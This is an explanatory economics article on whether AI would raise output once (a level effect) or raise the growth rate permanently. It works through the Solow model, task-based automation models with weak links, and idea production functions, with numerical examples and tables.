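# Whether AI raises the level of economic output once or its growth rate for good

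## What is the difference between a higher level of output and a higher growth rate?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP) adjusted for inflation. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much work that only people could do a few years ago, which should make economies more productive. Economists disagree about the form this gain will take. AI might raise the level of output, possibly by a lot, after which output would keep growing at its old rate. Or it might raise the growth rate itself.

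A *level effect* is a lasting rise in output above its old path, with growth eventually returning to its old rate. A *growth-rate effect* is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate, so output keeps moving further above its old path. The two are easy to confuse because a level effect also speeds up growth while the economy moves to the higher path. This *transitional growth* fades as the economy reaches that path, which can take decades.

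The light bulb is a good example of a level effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports that productivity grew faster while homes and firms were adopting electric light, and that the extra growth faded once the market was saturated. Output per hour stayed higher than it would have been without electric light.

### How the two look on a graph

The difference is easiest to see on a ratio scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies output by the same factor (as in 1, 2, 4, 8), so equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that a straight line on such a graph means a constant growth rate and a steeper line means faster growth.

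On a logarithmic scale, a level effect makes the line of output steeper for some years, the period of transitional growth, and then the line runs parallel to its old path. A growth-rate effect makes the line permanently steeper, so it keeps moving further from the old path. On an ordinary scale, even a pure level effect looks like a widening gap, because a lasting 10% gain is worth more dollars every year as the economy grows.

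*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory by Trammell and Korinek (2023), charts US output per person since 1820 on a ratio scale. The line is close to straight, which means output per person grew at a roughly constant rate. Their chart of world output per person since 1500 bends upward, because countries switched to industrial growth at different times. Steady growth therefore describes certain countries over the last two centuries, and Trammell and Korinek warn against treating it as a law of nature.

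### The same decade, two different futures

Take an economy that grows 2% a year and let AI change it in one of two ways. In case A, AI raises the level of output by 10%, spread evenly over ten years, and growth then goes back to 2%. In case B growth rises to 3% and stays there. With output at the start set to 1:

| Years from the start | No AI | Case A: 10% higher level | Case B: 3% growth for good |
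|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.219 | 1.341 | 1.344 |
| 20 | 1.486 | 1.635 | 1.806 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 2.96 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 7.97 | 19.2 |

For the first ten years, the economy in case A grows 2.98% a year, which no statistical office could distinguish from the 3% in case B. In year 11, growth in case A drops back to 2%. After 50 years, the economy in case B is 48% larger.

So a forecast that AI will "add 1 point a year for a decade" is consistent with either a one-time rise in the level of output or a permanently higher growth rate, because it doesn't cover growth after the tenth year.

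It would be wrong to conclude that level effects are the small ones. A level gain of 63%, again spread over ten years, would mean growth of about 7% a year for a decade, and it would keep the economy ahead of case B until year 50. Someone living through that decade would hardly call it a disappointment. (This is one reason to think about levels before growth rates, as Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise.)

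### Why a one-off improvement does not raise growth for good

The standard explanation comes from the Solow model, which the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. It starts from a *production function*, a rule that gives the output an economy can get from its inputs. The usual version is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output and L is labour. K is *capital*, meaning machines, buildings, software and other durable things people have made in order to produce more. A is *total factor productivity* (TFP), or output per unit of capital and labour combined. CORE Econ points out that better management and stronger competition between firms can raise A, as better technology does, because A covers everything that affects output apart from the counted inputs.

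The exponent α is capital's share of income when markets are competitive. The graduate textbook chapter *The Solow model* puts labour's share at about two thirds, which leaves one third for capital. Because α is below 1, capital has diminishing returns. Whelan's lecture notes, *The Solow Model* (2021), give the example of a firm with ten workers. It will want ten computers and perhaps a few spares, but any more would add little to output. With α at one third, 10% more capital raises output by only about 3%.

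In the model, people add to the capital stock by saving and investing a fixed fraction of output, and a fixed fraction of the stock wears out every year. Suppose they save 21%, 5% of capital wears out, and output grows 2% a year. Capital then settles at 0.21/(0.05 + 0.02), or three times yearly output, which is about the ratio found in actual economies. At that ratio, investment is just enough to replace worn-out capital and let the stock grow 2% along with output. The economy is then on a *balanced growth path*, where output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate.

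Now let people save a fifth more, 25.2% of output instead of 21%. Capital starts to grow faster than output. Each additional machine adds less than the one before, though, and it wears out just as fast, so the extra investment goes more and more into replacement. The build-up ends when capital reaches 3.6 times output. To see what this does to output, rearrange the production function so that it gives output per worker:

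Y/L = A^(1/(1−α)) · (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

With α at one third, the exponents are 1.5 and 0.5. Raising the ratio of capital to output by 20% therefore multiplies output by 1.2^0.5, an increase of about 9.5%. Growth then returns to 2%. Another period of faster growth would require another rise in the saving rate, which cannot exceed 100% of income.

A one-off rise in TFP works in much the same way, except that capital enlarges it. Suppose some invention makes A 10% higher once and for all:

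1. Output rises 10% at once, with the same machines and the same workers.
2. People save the same fraction of a larger output, so investment also rises 10%, and capital begins to catch up.
3. The added capital raises output further, which raises investment again. Each round is a third the size of the last, and 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on adds up to 1.5.
4. Capital is back at three times output when both are higher by a factor of 1.1^1.5, or about 15%.

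The factor 1/(1−α), here 1.5, is the capital multiplier. It depends somewhat on the capital share. At 0.4, the value CORE Econ uses, the same invention eventually adds 17%. The multiplier also depends on where A appears in the formula. In the graduate textbook's version, A multiplies only labour, and 10% more A eventually yields 10% more output because the definition of A already includes the role of capital.

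The last third of the gain comes slowly. In this example, the economy closes a little under 5% of the remaining gap each year, so half of it remains after about 15 years. As capital catches up, it adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth at first, and less every year. An economist who measured growth during those years would find it above normal and could easily mistake the long transition for a lasting rise in the growth rate.

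For growth to stay higher, TFP has to keep growing faster. Whelan shows that if TFP grows at a rate g every year, output per worker grows at g/(1−α) along the balanced path, so TFP growth of 1.33% a year supports 2% growth. With a constant workforce, case B requires TFP to grow permanently at 2% a year. Case A requires a single rise in TFP of about 6.6%, and the capital accumulation that follows produces the rest of the increase in output.

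The multiplier also affects how to read growth statistics. *Growth accounting* splits past growth into the part that comes from more inputs and a remainder, which economists take as their estimate of TFP growth. CORE Econ finds that US output per worker grew 1.6% a year from 1960 to 2019, with 0.5 percentage points due to more capital per worker and 1.1 to TFP. The split is correct as bookkeeping, but in the Solow model capital per worker keeps growing only because TFP keeps rising. Whelan therefore warns that such figures understate technology's contribution.

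The best test of the Solow model's account of capital is a sudden loss of capital, after which growth should be fast for a time and then return to normal. Germany and Japan fit that pattern after the Second World War. Whelan also cites a study of Vietnam by Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, who found little lasting difference by 2002 between heavily bombed regions and the rest. The study compared regions with one another, so it would not detect damage to the whole country. These cases are decent evidence that economies return to a path, but they don't show what sets the slope of that path, because the Solow model takes growth in A as given.

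### Where the distinction comes from

Solow was reacting to earlier work by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who assumed that technology fixes the amount of capital needed to produce each unit of output. If that were true, a country with labour to spare could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that he had found this way of raising growth implausible, but he could no longer say why.

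Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, let firms substitute capital for labour and showed that, under ordinary diminishing returns, the ratio of capital to labour moves toward a stable value wherever it starts. An economy that starts below that value grows faster than its labour force until it gets there. Saving determines the final level of income per worker but not the final growth rate. Technical progress enters only toward the end, as a multiplier A(t) on the whole production function. (The article misprints long-run output growth as n + ag/b; in its notation, the correct rate is n + g/b.) Dimand and Spencer (2009), in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*, quote Solow reminding an audience that the Australian economist Trevor Swan published the essentials of the same model in the same year.

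The names came later, when *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988) distinguished "growth effects", which alter the growth rate along a balanced path, from "level effects", or "changes that raise or lower balanced growth paths without affecting their slope". Lucas complained that even sophisticated discussions confused the two. His main example was trade. Suppose a country removes trade barriers that had cost it 5% of output (an enormous effect, in Lucas's view), and the gain arrives over ten years. Annual growth is half a percentage point higher for that decade, then returns to its previous rate.

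Lucas did not think this settled the matter. Some countries that opened to trade had grown very fast, which he called a real paradox for the theory. Much of the 1988 paper develops a different model, in which people accumulate skills as well as machines. In that model, more time spent learning can mean permanently faster growth, provided that skills do not become harder to add to as they accumulate. Otherwise, the growth of skills eventually dies out however much time people spend on learning.

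The part of Solow's 1956 article that matters most for AI is an exception, an economy that can produce with capital alone. If capital is productive enough and people save enough, capital and output per worker rise without limit even if technology doesn't improve, and a higher saving rate raises long-run growth. So whether a change has only a level effect depends on how strongly returns to capital diminish, and machines that can replace workers could make them diminish less.

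### What this leaves open for AI

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a later, peer-reviewed version of their paper, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) argue from suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs to two classes of invention with longer-lasting effects than the light bulb. One is the general purpose technology, which spreads widely, prompts further inventions and keeps improving. The other is the "invention in the method of invention", which makes research cheaper. As a sign of continuing improvement, they point to graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. A $349 processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024.

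That is evidence that the gains can continue after adoption stops. It is weaker evidence for a growth-rate effect as defined here, because a technology that improves for forty years and then stalls also produces a level effect, with a very long transition.

A growth-rate effect raises growth to a new constant rate, such as 3% instead of 2%. On a ratio scale, the line showing output becomes steeper but stays straight. If the growth rate keeps rising without limit, the line curves upward, and economists call this *explosive growth*.

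Whether AI raises the level of output or its growth rate depends on which tasks it automates, how completely it automates them, and whether automation continues. If AI makes a fixed set of tasks cheaper, the effect is much like a one-off rise in A. If it keeps automating new tasks, the effect can be like continuing growth in A, for as long as there are tasks left to automate. If machines can do every task, labour no longer limits output, and the economy may come to resemble Solow's exception. Automating research changes how fast A grows, and the outcome then depends on the idea production function, which describes how research effort and existing technology produce new technology.

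## What happens to growth when AI automates the production of goods and services?

Suppose AI takes over work in factories, offices and shops but not in research. Technology, the A of the Solow model, then improves at the same rate as it would have without AI, so any change in growth has to come from the way firms combine machines and people. Automating production can raise the growth rate in several cases, but in one important case it raises only the level of output because, as in the Solow model, faster growth needs faster growth in A.

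Economists usually study this question with a *task model*, in which production requires many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998. In their 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones simplified Zeira's model, then changed its central assumption and got very different results for growth.

### Zeira's model

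In Zeira's model, total output is a product of the outputs of n tasks:

Y = A · X1^α1 · X2^α2 · … · Xn^αn

The exponents measure how important each task is, and they add up to 1. One worker can produce one unit of any task. Once firms have automated a task, one unit of capital can do the same. If firms divide machines and workers efficiently among the tasks, the formula reduces (apart from a constant that doesn't matter here) to

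Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

This is Solow's production function again, but α is now the combined weight of the automated tasks, so automation raises it.

In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1−α), where α is the share of tasks that are automated and g is the growth rate of technology, A. If g is 1% a year and α is 0.35, output per worker grows by 1/0.65, or 1.54%, a year. If a wave of automation raises α to 0.45 and then stops, growth rises to 1/0.55, or 1.82%, and stays there. Growth rises because the capital multiplier, 1/(1−α), is larger when machines do more of the work, and it applies to every new invention. After 50 years, the faster growth alone puts output per worker about 15% above its old path.

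A single wave of automation in production can therefore raise the long-run growth rate, but only if technology keeps improving and the improvements make machines more productive. Automation increases the multiplier on g, the rate of technological progress, so it has no effect on long-run growth if g is zero. Trammell and Korinek separate progress that makes capital more productive from progress that makes labour more productive. In their version, output per worker grows at α/(1−α) times the growth rate of capital's productivity, plus the growth rate of labour's productivity. If technology only makes workers more productive, the term containing α is zero, and automation doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

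Zeira's model does not fit the historical record well. If automation raises α, both the growth rate and capital's share of income should have risen as machines spread. Aghion and colleagues point out that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, even though production was being automated during that time.

### Weak links

Zeira's model multiplies tasks together, which implies that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, equals 1. If a task becomes twice as plentiful, its price halves, so firms spend the same share of their budget on it. Enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. If σ is below 1, doubling the quantity of a task cuts its price by more than half, so firms spend a smaller share on it, and no amount of it can make up for a severe enough shortage of another. The tasks that improve slowly then become the *weak links*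 that limit total output.

William Baumol described the same pattern across industries in 1967. Productivity rose quickly in farming and manufacturing, which then shrank as a share of the economy, while services, where productivity rose more slowly, took up a larger share.

Aghion and colleagues therefore rebuilt the model with σ below 1. Let β be the share of tasks that firms have automated. They spread capital evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/β, and workers evenly over the rest, so each gets L/(1−β). Output is then

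Y = A · [β · (K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β) · (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5 this becomes much simpler:

Y = A / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

Output falls as the terms in the bracket grow. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 shrinks the labour term exactly as much as multiplying the workforce by (0.5/0.4)², or 1.56, would. It increases the capital term as much as losing 31% of the machines would. When σ is below 1, automation therefore acts like more productive labour combined with a smaller supply of capital. Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, since one might expect automation to make capital more productive.

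For example, if an economy has 100 workers and 100 tasks, automating 50 tasks leaves two workers for each remaining task. Automating 60 leaves two and a half, which is 25% more. Labour is also scarce in a fifth fewer tasks, which at σ = 0.5 multiplies effective labour by another 1.25. For other values of σ, automation multiplies effective labour by (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)), as Aghion and colleagues show in their lecture slides.

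In this model, automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. Otherwise, firms would do better to leave the work with people.

### One wave of automation when tasks are weak links

How much an economy gains from raising the share of tasks it automates from 50% to 60% depends on how plentiful its capital is. Suppose capital initially earns a third of income and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. With the same machines and workers, output immediately rises by about 10%. Once capital has grown enough to restore its old ratio to output, the total gain is 22%.

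If technology also keeps making machines better, capital eventually becomes so abundant that only the labour tasks limit output. The gain then approaches the full (0.5/0.4)², about 56%. In both cases growth returns to g, the rate of technical progress, provided that people save enough for capital to keep up. The automated share therefore affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

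That is a level effect however large the wave is, as long as people still do some essential task. With σ = 1, the same wave would have raised growth permanently. The two models give different results because they assume different values of σ, which economists can try to measure.

### How large a level effect can be

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider the gain in an extreme version of the weak-links case, in which a fixed set of tasks becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes.

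1. Split the tasks into those that AI will make infinitely productive and all the others. Output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ is the sum of one term for each group.
2. In competitive markets, each group's share of that sum equals its share of total costs. Call the share of the group to be automated s, so the others account for 1−s.
3. Let the automated group's output go to infinity. Because σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, and the group's term goes to zero.
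4. The sum is now 1−s times its old value. Solving for output gives

New output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer.

| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
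| Software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18% where the table has 19%, apparently because they rounded down.) In his talk to Stanford alumni, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) summed up the software result by saying that infinite software would make the country just 2% richer. That figure assumes σ = 0.5, and with the 0.3 that he and Tonetti now prefer, the gain would be less than half as large.

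These figures seem very small for infinite productivity, partly because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed. The cognitive workers whom AI replaces do not take other jobs, and nobody uses the extra income to build more machines. If all of those workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the immediate gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% rather than 19%. Once capital had caught up, output would be about 2.7 times its old level. That is surely too optimistic, since a tax accountant would need time to become an electrician, and many never would. But it suggests that 19% is closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate.

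### What is known about σ

Most of the evidence concerns substitution between capital and labour, which is broader than σ. When wages rise, firms shift toward the things machines already make, and they also automate more tasks. Estimates of capital-labour substitution can include both responses, while σ covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper bounds on σ. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that supports a mean of 0.3, along with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young.

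According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), calibrated models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on aggregate estimates for capital and labour. If those estimates are upper bounds, these models probably overstate how easily tasks replace one another. For research tasks, the paper uses 0.61, a value from the research group Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In Jones and Tonetti's production formula, infinitely productive cognitive work adds 19% to output at an elasticity of 0.3, adds 89% at 0.61, and multiplies output by about seven at 0.83.

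Computers provide more direct evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have kept growing. Instead, the fall in price outweighed the growth in quantity, as expected with σ below 1. Firms were also finding new uses for computers during those years, which should have pushed the share up, so the decline is stronger evidence than it would otherwise be. Still, computing is only one input, and the data come from a 2024 release that predates much of the recent spending on AI.

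All these estimates describe economies in which machines could not do most cognitive work. Trammell and Korinek note that substitutability may change over time and may depend on the amount of capital. They discuss William Nordhaus's scenario, in which AI pushes the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. Labour would then no longer be essential, and with enough saving, capital accumulation alone could sustain faster growth. Nordhaus looked for early signs of this, such as a rising capital share together with faster growth, and concluded that the evidence as of 2020 was on balance against it. That evidence predates the current generation of AI, so it is weak evidence about the next few decades.

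*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to the assumption of weak links. The evidence that σ has been below 1 is fairly good. Whether it is 0.3 or 0.6 is much less certain, and that difference is enough to determine whether the gain is modest or historic.

### Automation that continues

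Even with σ below 1, automating production can change the growth rate if it continues. Aghion and colleagues show that if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, effective labour grows at that fraction divided by 1−σ. If that fraction is 1% and σ is 0.5, output per worker eventually grows 2% a year with no other technical progress.

If 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, the number of newly automated tasks falls over time, and after a century people still do 37% of the tasks they started with. Growth holds up because a constant workforce concentrates on fewer tasks, so the number of workers per task keeps rising at the same rate. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income settles at around one third even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Labour earns the rest because the few things people still do are expensive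 and everything else is cheap.

This result fits the stable growth of the twentieth century much better than Zeira's model does, but it depends on some convenient assumptions. Automation has to be the only source of progress. If machines also get better at tasks they already do, growth generally doesn't settle at a constant rate. In another of the simulations, A grows 2% a year, automation proceeds at the pace that keeps capital's share constant, and the growth rate keeps rising. People must also save enough to equip the newly automatable tasks. Otherwise firms leave some of those tasks to workers, and capital limits growth.

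Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that the 2% growth of the past came from steady automation. If so, AI that only continued automation at the same pace would leave the growth rate unchanged. To raise growth from 2% to 3% in the example above, AI would have to increase the fraction automated each year from 1% to 1.5% and keep it there.

Automation also has to be able to continue. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, gives one reason why it might. In their model, data make machines more productive, and the economy directs extra capital toward the tasks with the least data, which helps those tasks catch up. They prove that automation then approaches 100% from any starting point, provided that σ is below a threshold set by how quickly the returns to data diminish. The proof applies only to the model, and it is still an open question whether machines can learn every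 task from data.

Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if machines never learn the last 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Making the other 95% infinitely productive multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3 and 20 at σ = 0.5. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. The whole episode might last a century or more, but it would still be a level effect, though a very large one.

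### Automation that is complete

If machines can do every task, the production function becomes Y = A·K, the exception Solow identified in 1956, where Y is output, K is capital and A is output per unit of capital. Capital has no diminishing returns because production no longer depends on scarce labor. The growth rate is therefore the saving rate times A, minus the rate at which capital wears out.

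In the economy from the Solow example, people save 21% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and capital is three times output. With full automation, A is then one third, and growth is 0.21/3 − 0.05, or 2% a year. This is no faster than before, but growth no longer depends on technical progress. If people save 25.2% instead, growth rises permanently to 3.4%. In the ordinary Solow model, the same increase in saving raised output once, by 9.5%.

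More productive machines also raise the growth rate of output, rather than just its level as they used to. If A were one half instead of one third, growth would be 5.5%.

If technology (A) also keeps improving, growth becomes explosive. With A rising 1% a year, the economy in this example grows 3% a year at first, 7.5% after 50 years and 15% after a century. This requires no change in research, because the steady improvement in technology that produces constant growth in Solow's model is enough.

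When σ is below 1, automation must cover every task, including making the machines, to produce lasting growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which robots can replace people in producing goods, but building robots also takes labour. If human workers remain essential to building robots, robots raise the ceiling on output but don't produce lasting growth. Growth continues only if one unit of robot labour can produce more than one new unit of robot labour.

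A shortage of something other than labour could also limit growth. If production needs land, and other inputs cannot easily replace it, output approaches an upper limit even when machines do all the work. Economists who use the A·K model assume that no such resource limits output, at least over the period they care about.

### New tasks for people

Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over many tasks, but people have also taken on new ones, such as maintaining databases. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, researchers can either find ways to automate existing tasks or invent new ones that, at first, only people can do. Aghion and colleagues note that if researchers invent tasks as fast as they automate them, the automated share of tasks stays constant, and so do capital's share of income and the growth rate.

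In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, each new task replaces an old one, and people are more productive at newer tasks. Machines take over the oldest tasks while people move on to the newest. Output per worker then grows as fast as human productivity rises from one generation of tasks to the next. Automation never reduces the fraction of the work that people do, because new tasks offset the automated ones.

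The balance between automation and the creation of new tasks is not just assumed, because incentives tend to restore it. When automation gets ahead, there isn't enough capital to use all of it, so inventing further ways to automate brings little reward. When new tasks get ahead, too much work depends on people, and automation becomes more profitable. These incentives do not guarantee balance, however. If AI makes it much easier to automate tasks than to invent them, the equilibrium can shift toward more automation and a smaller share of income for labour.

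Jones and Tonetti object that if σ is below 1, a new task added to the old ones is another potential weak link and can easily reduce output. New tasks help in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model because they replace old ones. Jones and Tonetti prefer to think of a fixed list of permanent tasks and new procedures for doing them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for instance, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. On that view, no new human tasks arise to offset automation, and the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the existing ones.

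### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened to US TFP growth if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. They find that the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023, or about 1.0 of the actual 1.2 percentage points a year.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker, on the whole, does not. They estimate that the productivity of machines at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. Weighted by capital's average income share of 35%, that gap accounts for essentially all growth in total factor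 productivity.

If no new tasks had been automated after 1950, improving machines would have made the already automated tasks cheap, and with σ at 0.3 those tasks would have accounted for less and less of total costs. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, compared with an actual 42% in 2023. Rapid progress in such a small part of the economy would have added very little to growth. Capital's share stayed up because firms kept automating new tasks.

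The direction of this result follows from weak links and is unlikely to be wrong as long as σ is well below 1. The 87% figure is much less certain. It falls to 57% when σ is 0.1. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version, which used σ = 0.5, it was 134%. A share above 100% is possible there only because the model estimates that everything except automation reduced productivity. A summary of *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), their February talk in the online seminar series Markus' Academy, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". Some of the variation comes from different definitions and time periods, but the estimate has changed too much in three months to be reliable yet.

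The measurement of automation is the weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's analysis, and in the January version they called these data the key "weak link" in their results. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, firms had automated about a third of tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023, which is equivalent to automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. For the motor industry, Jones and Tonetti told the tool to include only tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, so the estimates deliberately leave out new kinds of work. They have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to see how much the answers vary.

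Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend heavily on that 1.7%. If the true rate is half as high, the lower bound on the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The March version leaves the figure for lost growth blank in that case, but their formula gives a lower bound of only about 0.04 points a year, or about 3% of TFP growth. The exercise also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to take over, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that inventors would presumably have turned to other things.

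Taken at face value, the estimates imply that, with σ at 0.3, each additional percentage point in the yearly rate of automation adds about 1.4 points to the growth of effective labour. To raise long-run growth by 1 point by automating production alone, AI would have to lift the rate from 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year to about 2.4% and keep it there. At that rate, the share of tasks that people still do, 19% in 2023, would halve in a little under 30 years instead of 40.

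## What happens to growth when AI automates research?

In the models so far, technology (A) improved at a rate set outside the model. If AI does research while people still do essential work in making goods, AI affects growth by changing how fast A rises. New technology drives long-run growth, but in the models that fit the past best, a one-time boost to research raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. For growth to stay higher, research input has to keep growing faster than before.

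### The idea production function

Research matters so much for living standards because ideas are *nonrival*, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody only has to write the program once.

The *idea production function* describes how research produces new technology:

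New technology per year = θ · R^λ · A^φ

R is research input, which has mostly meant researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make it easier to add to A, and negative if they make it harder, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first.

The long-run growth rate follows in a few steps:

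1. Divide by A to get the growth rate of technology: g = θ · R^λ / A^(1−φ).
2. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast.
3. If research input grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g.
4. Setting the two equal gives g = λn/(1−φ).

So when φ is below 1, long-run growth depends on how fast research input grows, not on how much there is. This is the central result of *semi-endogenous* growth theory.

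The examples below use λ = 1, φ = −2 and research input that grows 3% a year, so technology grows 1% a year. According to Charles Jones, US data imply roughly this value of φ when λ is 1. The 3% is realistic, since research employment in the OECD countries, China and Russia grew 3.0% a year between 2003 and 2018. These values make g proportional to R/A³. When A rises 1%, A³ rises about 3%, so research input has to grow about 3% a year to keep technology growing at 1%.

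Aghion and colleagues model goods production as Y = A·L, where A is technology and L is the number of people making goods, so output per worker grows exactly as fast as technology. If A is instead total factor productivity (TFP), ordinary capital enlarges the gains, as in the Solow model. With a capital share of one third, a 26% increase in TFP eventually raises output per worker by 41%.

### Why φ decides what a one-time boost does

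In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ equals 1. A then drops out of the growth formula, leaving g = θ·R^λ, so a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth. If λ = 1, growth is 1% and AI doubles research input once, growth rises to 2% and stays there. After a century, technology is 2.7 times as advanced as it would have been without the doubling.

In 1995, Charles Jones pointed out that this model does not fit the data. If research input grows 3% a year and φ is 1, the growth rate itself should rise 3% a year, from 1% to about 4.5% after 50 years. Research effort has risen enormously since the 1930s, but US TFP growth has been flat or falling. Jones therefore let φ be below 1, which makes the same doubling of research a level effect. In *Growth*, Jones (1998) compares these models and shows that when φ is below 1, the share of people who work in research affects long-run income but not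 long-run growth. Zou (2025), in *Semi-Endogenous Growth with Automation and A.I*, finds the same split between level and growth effects when AI does some of the research.

In the late 1990s, several economists tried to reconcile Romer's result with the rise in research by suggesting that a larger economy has more kinds of products, each of which needs its own research. More researchers then spread over more products, so research per product stays constant, and so does growth. A boost that raised research on every product would still raise growth for good. But Jones shows that this works only if φ is exactly 1 within each product line and the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. If products multiply more slowly than population, growth accelerates, and if they multiply faster, long-run growth depends on population growth again.

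Even if φ is exactly 1, more research may not raise growth much. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which experiments have to be done one after another, so adding researchers can only raise the growth rate toward a fixed ceiling. Automating research would bring growth closer to that ceiling.

The difference between φ = 1 and φ below 1 is sharp in the very long run but much less so over a lifetime. If φ is 0.9 and research input grows just fast enough to sustain 1% growth, doubling that input raises growth to 2%, and growth is still 1.9% 50 years later. Growth eventually returns to 1%, so this is technically a level effect, but technology ends up about a thousand times more advanced than it would have been without the doubling. With φ at −2, most of the extra growth is gone within 25 years.

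### What a doubling and a tenfold rise in research would do

The size of the level effect also follows from the growth formula. On a balanced growth path g is constant, so A^(1−φ) must be proportional to R^λ. Multiplying research input by m therefore eventually multiplies technology by

m^(λ/(1−φ))

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the exponent is one third. Doubling research raises technology by 26% and a tenfold rise multiplies it by 2.15. (Charles Jones uses the same exponent to estimate what the development of China, India and other countries could add. Three times as many researchers would raise income by a factor of 1.44, and seven times as many by 1.91.)

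Getting there takes a long time. Each boost in this table happens all at once, and research input then goes back to growing 3% a year.

| Years after the boost | Growth if research doubles | Technology above old path | Growth if research rises tenfold | Technology above old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.59% | 8% | 3.0% | 49% |
| 25 | 1.31% | 15% | 1.74% | 79% |
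| 50 | 1.13% | 21% | 1.25% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.03% | 25% | 1.05% | 112% |
| In the end | 1% | 26% | 1% | 115% |

Doubling research immediately doubles technology's growth rate, from 1% to 2%, because λ is 1. As technology rises above its old path, each further percentage gain takes more research. Once the technology level, A, is 26% above the old path, A³ is twice as high, so the doubled research produces only 1% growth again.

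The growth rate follows a logistic curve, the kind that also describes an animal population settling at the number its habitat can support. Here the rate approaches its limit from above. Call the long-run rate G and the rate just after the boost g0. The growth rate itself changes at the proportional rate (1−φ)(G − g), so it falls quickly while g is far above G and slowly once it is close. The solution is

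g(t) = G / (1 − (1 − G/g0) · e^(−λnt))

Ten years after the doubling, the growth rate is 1% / (1 − 0.5 · e^(−0.3)), or 1.59%. In the tenfold case, the rate falls by more than half within five years, to 4.4%, but stays well above normal for decades after that.

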